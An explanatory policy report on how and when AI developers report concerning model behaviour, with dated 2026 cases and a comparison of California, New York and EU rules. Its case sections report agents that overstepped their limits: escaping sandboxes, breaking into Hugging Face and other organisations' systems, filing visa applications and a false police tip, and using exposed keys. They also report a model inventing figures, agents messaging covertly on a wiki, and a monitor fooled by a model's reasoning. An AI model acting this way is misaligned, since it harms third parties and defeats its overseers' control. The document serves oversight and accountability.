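# When AI developers should report concerning model behaviour: timing, consultation with government, and disclosure duties

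## What developers report, to whom, and when the clock starts

Incident reporting means telling an outside body about a failure or close call so that others can respond, learn from it or hold someone responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries with formal reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. The practice is new in AI, and developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are still settling with governments what they must report, to whom and how fast. Much of the debate is over "concerning model behaviour", meaning conduct, harmful or not, that suggests a model may escape its instructions, its controls or human oversight.

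The question became pressing with agents. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, so that it can browse websites, run code, send messages and pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Developers train and test agents in closed environments known as sandboxes, and agents sometimes get out. Between July and October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action in training or testing, by the count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's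 name for AI.)

### What a developer may find

Some worrying behaviour turns up in tests where researchers place a model in an invented setting and give it a motive to lie or cheat. Wei and Heim cite a 2025 demonstration by Lynch and colleagues that models were capable of blackmail and deception. Such a test changes nothing outside it and leaves the developer's real controls intact, but the result is evidence about what the model might do elsewhere. It fits what Wei and Heim call a hazard, a condition that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. Findings of this sort have usually reached the public slowly. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI has admitted that it often waited until it could gather several instances into one report, or added them to the document that accompanies a new model.

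An uninstructed action with real effects is a different matter, even during a test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026 that it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had designed the exercise to test for this behaviour, and the website belonged to someone else.

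There are also near misses. Suppose an engineer finds that a sandbox had an open internet connection for a week. The logs show that no agent used it, but the next agent might have found it.

Developers' own categories do not always follow these distinctions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, covers any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which OpenAI calls "misalignment". Its first six reports included agents that shared files through a public website although their task required local files only. They also included a model that searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. The same model invented financial figures and presented them as data from the source it had failed to reach. Sharing the files broke a limit on where the agents could act. Inventing the figures,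 taken alone, looks more like dishonesty towards a user, and a rule written for escaped agents might not cover it.

### Control incidents, near misses and outside attackers

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has the most exact vocabulary so far. It contains ten voluntary practices from the US agencies for standards (NIST), electronic intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA). It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only policies, controls and measures that the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

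This definition does not require harm. An agent that leaves its sandbox has caused a control incident even if it touches nothing of value, whether the developer was training, testing or using it. The word "implicit" closes a loophole, since an operator cannot write down every act it would forbid. The word "significant" is the weak point, because the agencies leave severity scores to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

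The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Wei and Heim define it as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The harmless escape from the sandbox is therefore a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition but a full incident under the agencies'. Anyone comparing proposals to "include near misses" has to check which definition each proposal uses. The agencies' definition suits developers better because a developer can see that a control has failed long before it knows whether anyone was harmed.

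"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or message and the model obeys it as a command, and models in which someone has hidden a backdoor. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. They reason that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers unprompted. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery it was not meant to touch may cause a control incident without breaching any computer security.

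The distinction is practical because the two cases call for different responses. If an attacker hijacked the agent, security teams already have definitions and procedures for shutting the attacker out. The developer has to look at how it trained, confined and monitored the model if nobody directed the agent. NIST had drawn a similar line in slides for a May 2026 workshop, between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject that causes harm, although it grouped misuse by people with malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its general guidance on incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

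The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for the organisations an agent hits. A company that finds someone else's agent in its systems has to do the same cleanup whoever gave the order. That is right about the victim's needs, but a hijacked agent that compromises a computer system still causes a cybersecurity incident, so some reporting schemes still cover it. Timing is the more awkward problem, because on the day of discovery a developer may not know whether a planted instruction set the agent off. If the duty to report depended on the answer, it would not begin until the investigation ended.

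### Who can receive a report

Five sorts of recipient matter, and each can do something the others cannot.

- An affected party, such as the owner of a website that an agent entered, can revoke access, look for damage and warn its own users. It also holds evidence that the developer lacks, because its own logs record what the agent did there.
- A regulator can demand answers, order changes and impose penalties. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.
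- A security agency can compare the event with others it knows about, alert likely targets and help with defence. It usually has no power to punish the developer, which may make companies readier to talk to it.
- Other developers can check whether their own agents and sandboxes share the weakness. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) keeps this continuous exchange apart from incident reporting proper, which means a formal notification to a designated government body.
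- The public includes customers, researchers, insurers, journalists and legislators. They can test a developer's account against other evidence and press for changes. Hoefer points out that a candid report, with its record of what engineers knew and when, is just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

Some government recipients are neither regulators nor security agencies. One is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a technical centre within NIST. The federal practices direct voluntary reports on agents' conduct to CAISSI and the NSA. CAISSI has about $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A recipient may lack the staff to do everything it could in principle do with a report.

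What a useful report contains also depends on who receives it. A victim's security team needs times, addresses and a transcript of what the agent did. Frances Green notes in the National Law Review that the agencies want voluntary reports to government to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on the compromised system.

### The timeline and its two gaps

An event becomes public in five steps: the agent acts, the developer detects what it did, someone at the company judges that the event is reportable, the company notifies each recipient (seldom all on the same day), and the company publishes an account. A hypothetical case shows when each step might happen.

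| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | An agent under test places orders on a supplier's real website instead of a practice copy |
| 20 March | An engineer finds the orders in the logs |
| 24 March | The safety team judges the event reportable |
| 26 March | The developer tells a security agency |
| 9 April | The developer tells the supplier |
| 30 April | The developer publishes an account |

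The detection gap is the time between the event and the developer's discovery of it, which was 19 days in this case. The notice gap is the time between that discovery and the moment a given recipient learns of the event. It was 6 days for the agency, 20 for the supplier and 41 for the public. The supplier, who had orders to cancel, therefore learned of the event 39 days after it happened, and each gap accounted for about half of that delay.

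Better monitoring can shorten the detection gap, but a deadline that runs from discovery cannot. The notice gap depends on what people at the company decide after the discovery. Critics of a slow disclosure often add the two gaps together. Philadelphia's police did this when they complained of a delay of roughly two months over a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent them. Most of that time passed before Anthropic had noticed anything.

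During the notice gap, a developer decides whether an event is reportable, and if it decides against reporting, nobody outside may hear of it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew in 2026 that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under OpenAI's framework of September 2026, staff now sort cases into tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within twelve, but sets no fixed time for complex ones. Complex cases include those that may require notifying a third party, so a case that leaves an outsider with damage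 to repair could have no publication deadline.

If a rule starts the clock at the judgement, a developer can gain time by deliberating, but if it starts at detection, the developer must report before it understands what happened. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short first report soon after discovery, which the developer may amend as the investigation proceeds. That eases the problem of missing facts but doesn't settle which events are worth even a short report.

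### Asking before telling

Prior consultation means asking a regulator or security agency for advice or permission before filing a report, continuing an activity or publishing. Depending on the request, it delays the report, the activity or the publication.

A developer may ask an authority whether an event is reportable, and delay the formal report until it has an answer. The answer depends on which authority it asks, and a "no" from one doesn't remove a duty to report to another. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Californian officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports both facts.

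Asking the government for permission to continue holds up the training run, test or release. The federal practices include no such step. They leave the decision to restart to the company's own senior leadership, so requiring government permission would be a considerable addition.

The developer may also want to agree with an agency on when to publish and how much to include. The usual concern is that describing how an agent got into a system could teach others to do the same before the owner has repaired it. Wei and Heim accept that sharing details of security vulnerabilities carries risks, but they consider sharing information about safety hazards critical to learning. A report on an escaped agent often contains both, so the developer could describe the agent's behaviour early and wait to publish how it got in. The federal practices call for sharing details with the public, where appropriate,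 as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

In each case the developer has to describe what happened in order to ask for advice, so the agency it consults learns of the incident right away and only the other recipients have to wait. If the developer in the invented case had telephoned the security agency on 21 March and waited for advice, the agency's notice gap would have shrunk from six days to one, while the supplier's might have grown by however long the advice took. There are small exceptions, since a company can ask a hypothetical question without naming the victim, and an informal call may not count as a legal filing or reach the other offices that need to know. But anyone arguing for prior consultation has to justify making everyone else wait, since a report could have given the agency the same information.

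### How low a threshold, and who hears first

Proposals differ on how low to set the reporting threshold, the test an event must meet before a report is due. GovAI recommends that mandatory schemes cover near misses, as well as incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Wei and Heim also see value in reporting near misses, but warn that too low a threshold can overwhelm the system with reports of doubtful use. They are equally wary of vague thresholds. When American road-safety rules left unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the defects concerned safety. Part of the disagreement over thresholds is about capacity, and it would narrow if someone could show how many reports a low threshold would produce and how many of them a body like CAISSI could read.

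The other dispute is over whom the developer should tell first. Those who favour a security agency expect it to use the time before others are told to contain a danger that publicity would spread. Those who favour the affected party reply that the supplier in the example could have cancelled its orders on the first day if it had been told then. This question is separate from where to set the reporting threshold. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), for instance, combines a very low threshold with notice to government. Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's case that its system is safe for national security would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency.

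## How long developers took to report incidents in 2026

In every 2026 case where both delays are known, the developer took longer to discover the event than it then took to tell anyone outside. The table covers the seven main cases. All dates are in 2026, and an empty cell means the date is unknown.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected party | Notice to national government | Publication |
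|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July (one of the three not yet reached by 30 July) | | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | | | September |
| OpenAI at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | | | 10 September | |
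| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | | | | September |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 9 October |

Developers supplied the discovery dates, and outsiders have had few ways to check them. That may change for four of Anthropic's incidents, because the company has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR may read records from before and after the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

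### OpenAI and Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

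Hugging Face, the victim, was therefore the first to discover the attack and the first to publish. OpenAI's detection gap was seven to nine days, and its notice gap to the public was one day. OpenAI went from event to publication faster than any other developer in the table, and Hugging Face's earlier disclosure probably helped.

The delay is longer if it is counted from the first warning. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed to OpenAI's admission in its report that one of its teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate the significance of what it saw. OpenAI made its announcement seven or eight weeks later. It would be unfair to count all of that time as delay in reporting the Hugging Face attack, which had not yet happened in May. But the team had already detected concerning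 behaviour, and the process stopped at the next step, where a person has to judge that the event matters. A reporting deadline that ran from that judgement would not have started in May.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) records that the review began on Thursday 23 July, two days after the announcement, and that Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model that had been given a hacking exercise and wrongly told it had no internet access broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its findings on Thursday 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not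 noticed the break-ins. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second major laboratory that month to disclose hacks of this kind.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so its detection gap was 85 to 114 days, depending on the day it occurred. The notice gap was three days, including a weekend, for the organisations that Anthropic could reach, and six days for the public. These figures do not cover everyone affected. One of the models had put harmful code online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a company that Anthropic counts among the three organisations. Anthropic's July account gives no date for telling the owners of the other 14, although Anthropic wrote in September that it had notified all affected parties.

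Nobody noticed the incidents for three months, although the test records had contained evidence of them since April. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew that the test machines had a working internet connection. Nobody read most of the transcripts, which record what a model reasoned and did. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

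Anthropic stresses that it found the incidents through a proactive review, before any victim complained. Casar replies that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Both descriptions of those three days are fair. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have kept sampling transcripts and missing these incidents. This is only one case, but it is a clear example of a company finding its own incidents because a competitor had published.

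Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitoring would have done better. It reports that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but its newer after-the-fact monitors for sabotage and reckless conduct would have missed the incident with the harmful code. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, which reads that reasoning, accepted the argument. A developer can therefore overlook an incident even when automated monitors read every transcript.

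### Why the first search missed an incident

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, older than the other three. An early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, after failing to abort its task. The intrusion went undetected for somewhere between six and eight months, and Anthropic disclosed it less than two months after it was detected.

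The July search had missed this incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company had relied on agents because there were a great many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the tests in August while assembling material for METR, so outside scrutiny had again led Anthropic to an incident in its own files.

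Anthropic then ran a much broader search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training, testing and other work. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic's July search missed the fourth case, so that organisation heard roughly one to five weeks later than it would have if the search had been complete. A slower first search might have found all four cases at once, but if Anthropic had waited until it was sure of the full count, the victims it already knew about would have faced that delay instead. On these facts, the quick, incomplete notice was the better choice.

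Reporting quickly also made disclosure somewhat less accurate. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since the models seemed to believe that the real internet was part of the exercise. By September it thought that the models had been biased towards that conclusion and reckless in acting on it. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed, and blamed the limits of a preliminary analysis done in a hurry to disclose. The correction changed the explanation but not the identities of the victims or the dates of the three July incidents, which were the details the victims needed first.

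### The Medicare portal and Gemini

The total delay alone also reveals little in two other cases. OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles the country's public health insurance claims. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later. Counting from 18 June, that was 10 September, so accounts that date the notice to mid-September are a few days off. It is not clear which Australian office was told first, so the table leaves the affected party's cell empty.

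It is also unclear when OpenAI found the breach, and the 84-day total is consistent with discovery in either June or early September. If its staff found it in June, they left it unreported for most of that time, and the complaint should be about their candour. If they found it in early September, they reported it promptly, and the complaint should be about their monitoring.

Google confirmed in September, after press reports, that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. TechRadar puts the interval at roughly four months. This is the time to public confirmation, and Google may have known about the breaches, or told the three companies, much earlier. The evidence for both intervals is weaker than for Anthropic's cases because it comes from an opinion piece by an executive whose company sells security services.

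The total delay still matters to the victim, whichever gap caused it. The Mitiga executive points out that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, so the evidence of a break-in can be gone before anyone tells them about it. Australia was told about six days before that limit. The organisation in Anthropic's April incident was told between 88 and 117 days after the event, and the victim of the January incident waited far longer than 90 days. If these organisations kept logs for the typical period, they might have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model did inside their systems.

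### False forms and a false tip

On 9 October Anthropic published further cases, which it considered much less serious. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes models that submitted forms they should not have, exploited basic software flaws and got round restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one case arose during a company researcher's ordinary use of a model, rather than in testing.

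In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a made-up witness report about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. According to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the 18 July tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day.

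The detection gap was 72 days and the notice gap was 9. Even if Anthropic had telephoned the police on the day it found the tip, they would have learned of it ten weeks late. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but the two gaps add up to 81 days, which is closer to three months.

ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police department did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted it. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, where a filter had marked it as spam and kept it from investigators. Anthropic says cases like this one had minimal real-world impact. According to Search Engine Journal, the department responded that its own safeguards limited the damage and that this does not make the fabrication less serious. The city plans to explore regulatory protections with state and federal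 partners. The police published their account first, in a press release on the morning of 9 October. Business Standard notes that Anthropic acknowledged the release in its own report later that day.

The dates of the visa applications are less certain. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports one application in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025. If the 2025 date is right, those 19 went undetected for more than a year rather than three to nine weeks. The table uses HuffPost's dates because HuffPost draws on Anthropic's post and the Washington Post, while PJ Media is a partisan outlet. On either account, the May application went undetected for four to five months.

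According to the White House, Anthropic discovered these cases in late September. PJ Media reported that the company told the State Department on 8 October, so it took between 8 and 17 days to report them. The department had processed none of the applications.

Anthropic attributes the long detection gaps to the order in which it searched. In a passage that PJ Media quotes, the company says it started in July with cybersecurity tests, where internet access was supposed to be off, and looked for incidents as serious as the July ones. It later turned to tests that deliberately allowed internet access, and to milder cases. This was a sensible way to find the worst incidents first, but it left other tests running on live websites. If HuffPost's dates are right, a model filed 19 of the visa applications a week or more after the review began.

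The order of the search does not explain the delay after 28 September. Anthropic told the police that on finding the tip it had ended the automated test and added a check for future ones, and that it planned to publish a report. It told the police two days before the report came out, the State Department one day before, and the White House on the day it was published. Anthropic may have waited until its report was nearly ready and then told everyone at about the same time, although the dates alone cannot prove it. In July, when it had more serious incidents to report, it reached the victims within three days.

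The White House received the news through the Super Intelligence Force, which said that Anthropic had made contact "earlier today", according to The Business Times. The force was only days old, as President Trump had named its head on 4 October, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). Anthropic could not have told the force in September, although it could have told the agencies whose websites its models had used. The administration announced its demand for immediate disclosure on the day Anthropic made contact, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) attributes the demand to these incidents.

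### Incidents that outsiders found, and incidents nobody has found

Several other events of 2026 have too few known dates to include in the table. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. In the worst case, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), an agent created false online profiles to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code. Anthropic did not have to find the conduct itself because the institute reported it.

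On 4 September, a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed the activity of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the group had found about 18,000 posts in which agents exchanged messages, and OpenAI later confirmed the incident. OpenAI officials had already known about the wiki and had chosen to say nothing. In September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* lists the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau among these agencies. It also reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI.

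The Mitiga executive counts over 80 incidents, compared with the roughly 30 that developers have disclosed, and believes that about half reached an outside party. This is one person's count, but it is plausible that the disclosed figure is too low, because an incident enters the record only after it is found and published. This also distorts the gaps in the table.

The detection gaps in the table are probably too short, because it leaves out undetected incidents. If an agent entered a company's systems in March and nobody has noticed, that gap is still growing. The table also leaves out any incidents that developers found but have not disclosed. A developer that found an incident in April and has kept quiet since would have a longer notice gap than any listed. The German wiki incident might have remained undisclosed if outsiders had not found the posts. The pattern of long detection gaps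 and short notice gaps therefore holds for incidents that developers chose to disclose or had to acknowledge, but may not hold for the rest.

The table also can't be used to judge which company behaves worst. Four of the seven rows are Anthropic's, largely because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and gave dates for what it found. A company that had searched less would look better. Anthropic expects to publish more cases as it continues scanning.

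Developers reported very few near misses. Anthropic said in August that its models had exploited various faults in their test environments without compromising anything outside them, but it gave no dates or count.

### What members of Congress asked Anthropic

On 10 August, Casar and about 20 other House members sent Anthropic the letter mentioned above, with 17 numbered questions. They asked when each test began, when the model got into other companies' systems, when Anthropic learned of the intrusions and when it first contacted the victims. They also requested the logs and the company's internal rules on when an incident must go to senior leadership, affected parties or government.

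Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline. In his second letter, Casar called the reply insufficient. He wrote that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions, including the one about its internal rules. He also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic's public account is that neither company knew the connection was open until that week. But OpenAI's experience in May shows that staff can notice something odd without their leaders hearing of it, so it was reasonable for Casar to ask again.

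Casar also wanted a full answer on whether Anthropic could affirm that its three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's September disclosure showed that there were others. It also met some of his other requests, since it came with the transcript of the harmful-code incident and the results of follow-up experiments.

In the August letter, the members asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public. An answer would have shown what share of Anthropic's incidents had been disclosed. According to Casar, the company's reply did not address the question.

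## What current rules require developers to report

When the incidents of 2026 came to light, American law contained no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found only rules that might cover some of this behaviour. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, but this rule does not apply to developers whose shares are not publicly traded. All 50 states have data breach laws, which apply to the exposure of certain personal information. A model may lie to its developer or escape a test environment without exposing personal information or costing investors money.

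Several governments have since written or proposed rules for AI developers in particular.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": death, injury or catastrophe, or some kinds of deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
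| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | New York State | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice) | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
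| White House demand | Undefined | Immediately | Federal government and affected parties | None stated |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | None binding | CAISSI and the NSA | None, because the practices are voluntary |
| Australian plan | Undecided | "Rapidly" | Australian Government | "Significant", but undecided |

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

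California's law has been in force since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the reporting duty on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alteration or theft of them, if this results in death or injury;
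- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight.

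These definitions set a high threshold. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first item as long as nobody was hurt. The act's separate chapter on whistleblowers uses wider wording, which covers a theft of weights that damages property even if it injures no one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces that chapter in full.

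Only the provision on deception applies when no harm has occurred. Suppose a model doing routine programming inside the company deletes log entries to hide from a monitor that it is copying files to an outside server. Nobody is hurt and the copied files are worthless, but the model has deceived its developer to defeat the developer's monitoring. The developer must report this if the conduct also shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

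Tests designed to elicit the behaviour are exempt. If researchers had built an exercise to see whether the model would tamper with its logs, the result would not be reportable. Without this exception, developers would have to report to the state every time a safety test elicited the behaviour it was designed to detect. The exception does not cover log tampering discovered during a test of programming skill, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

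The remaining condition is harder to apply because the statute does not define "deceptive techniques" or set a way to measure how much one model's lie raises the chance of 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss. The developer makes the first judgement on both points. A model that leaves its sandbox openly may not have deceived anyone, so such an escape could fall outside every part of the definition if it injures nobody.

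### How a California report works

A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The statute does not specify whether the 15 days start when an engineer finds the event or when the company realises that it qualifies as a critical safety incident. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

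The report can be very short. California's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, so it has little reason to wait for a finished investigation. Members of the public can use the same channel, so a company that found an AI agent in its systems could notify California itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

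Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. The act does not require a developer to notify the organisation affected by its model, or to publish an account of the incident.

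Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only from large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

The state might also learn of some lesser events through a separate provision, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An assessment may well discuss an agent that got round its controls. But the provision does not require developers to list events, so a developer could leave out an event that it did not think was relevant to catastrophic risk.

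In California, Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but breaking it violates the California act. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against a company that chose to follow it. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA look like poor candidates for designation because they set no binding deadline.

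The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to change that one on its own initiative.

### New York and Illinois

LawAI, a research institute on AI law, points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Any gap in California's threshold therefore exists in those states too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the California law as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

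New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreed terms in December 2025, her office described the 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred, so the deadline may be less strict than it sounds. The terms also included an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

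A shorter deadline can produce a later report if it starts later. If a developer finds an event on 1 March and decides on 20 March that it qualifies, New York's report would be due on 23 March. California's would be due on 16 March if the deadline runs from the discovery, or on 4 April if it runs from the decision.

### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, which people often confuse because both use deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days.

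Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be one. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU duty covers more models. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what the provider submits.

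The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is lower than California's for harm to property, since it requires serious harm rather than a billion dollars' worth. But it has no equivalent of California's provision on deception, so a model that deceived its developer without causing any of these results would not meet the threshold.

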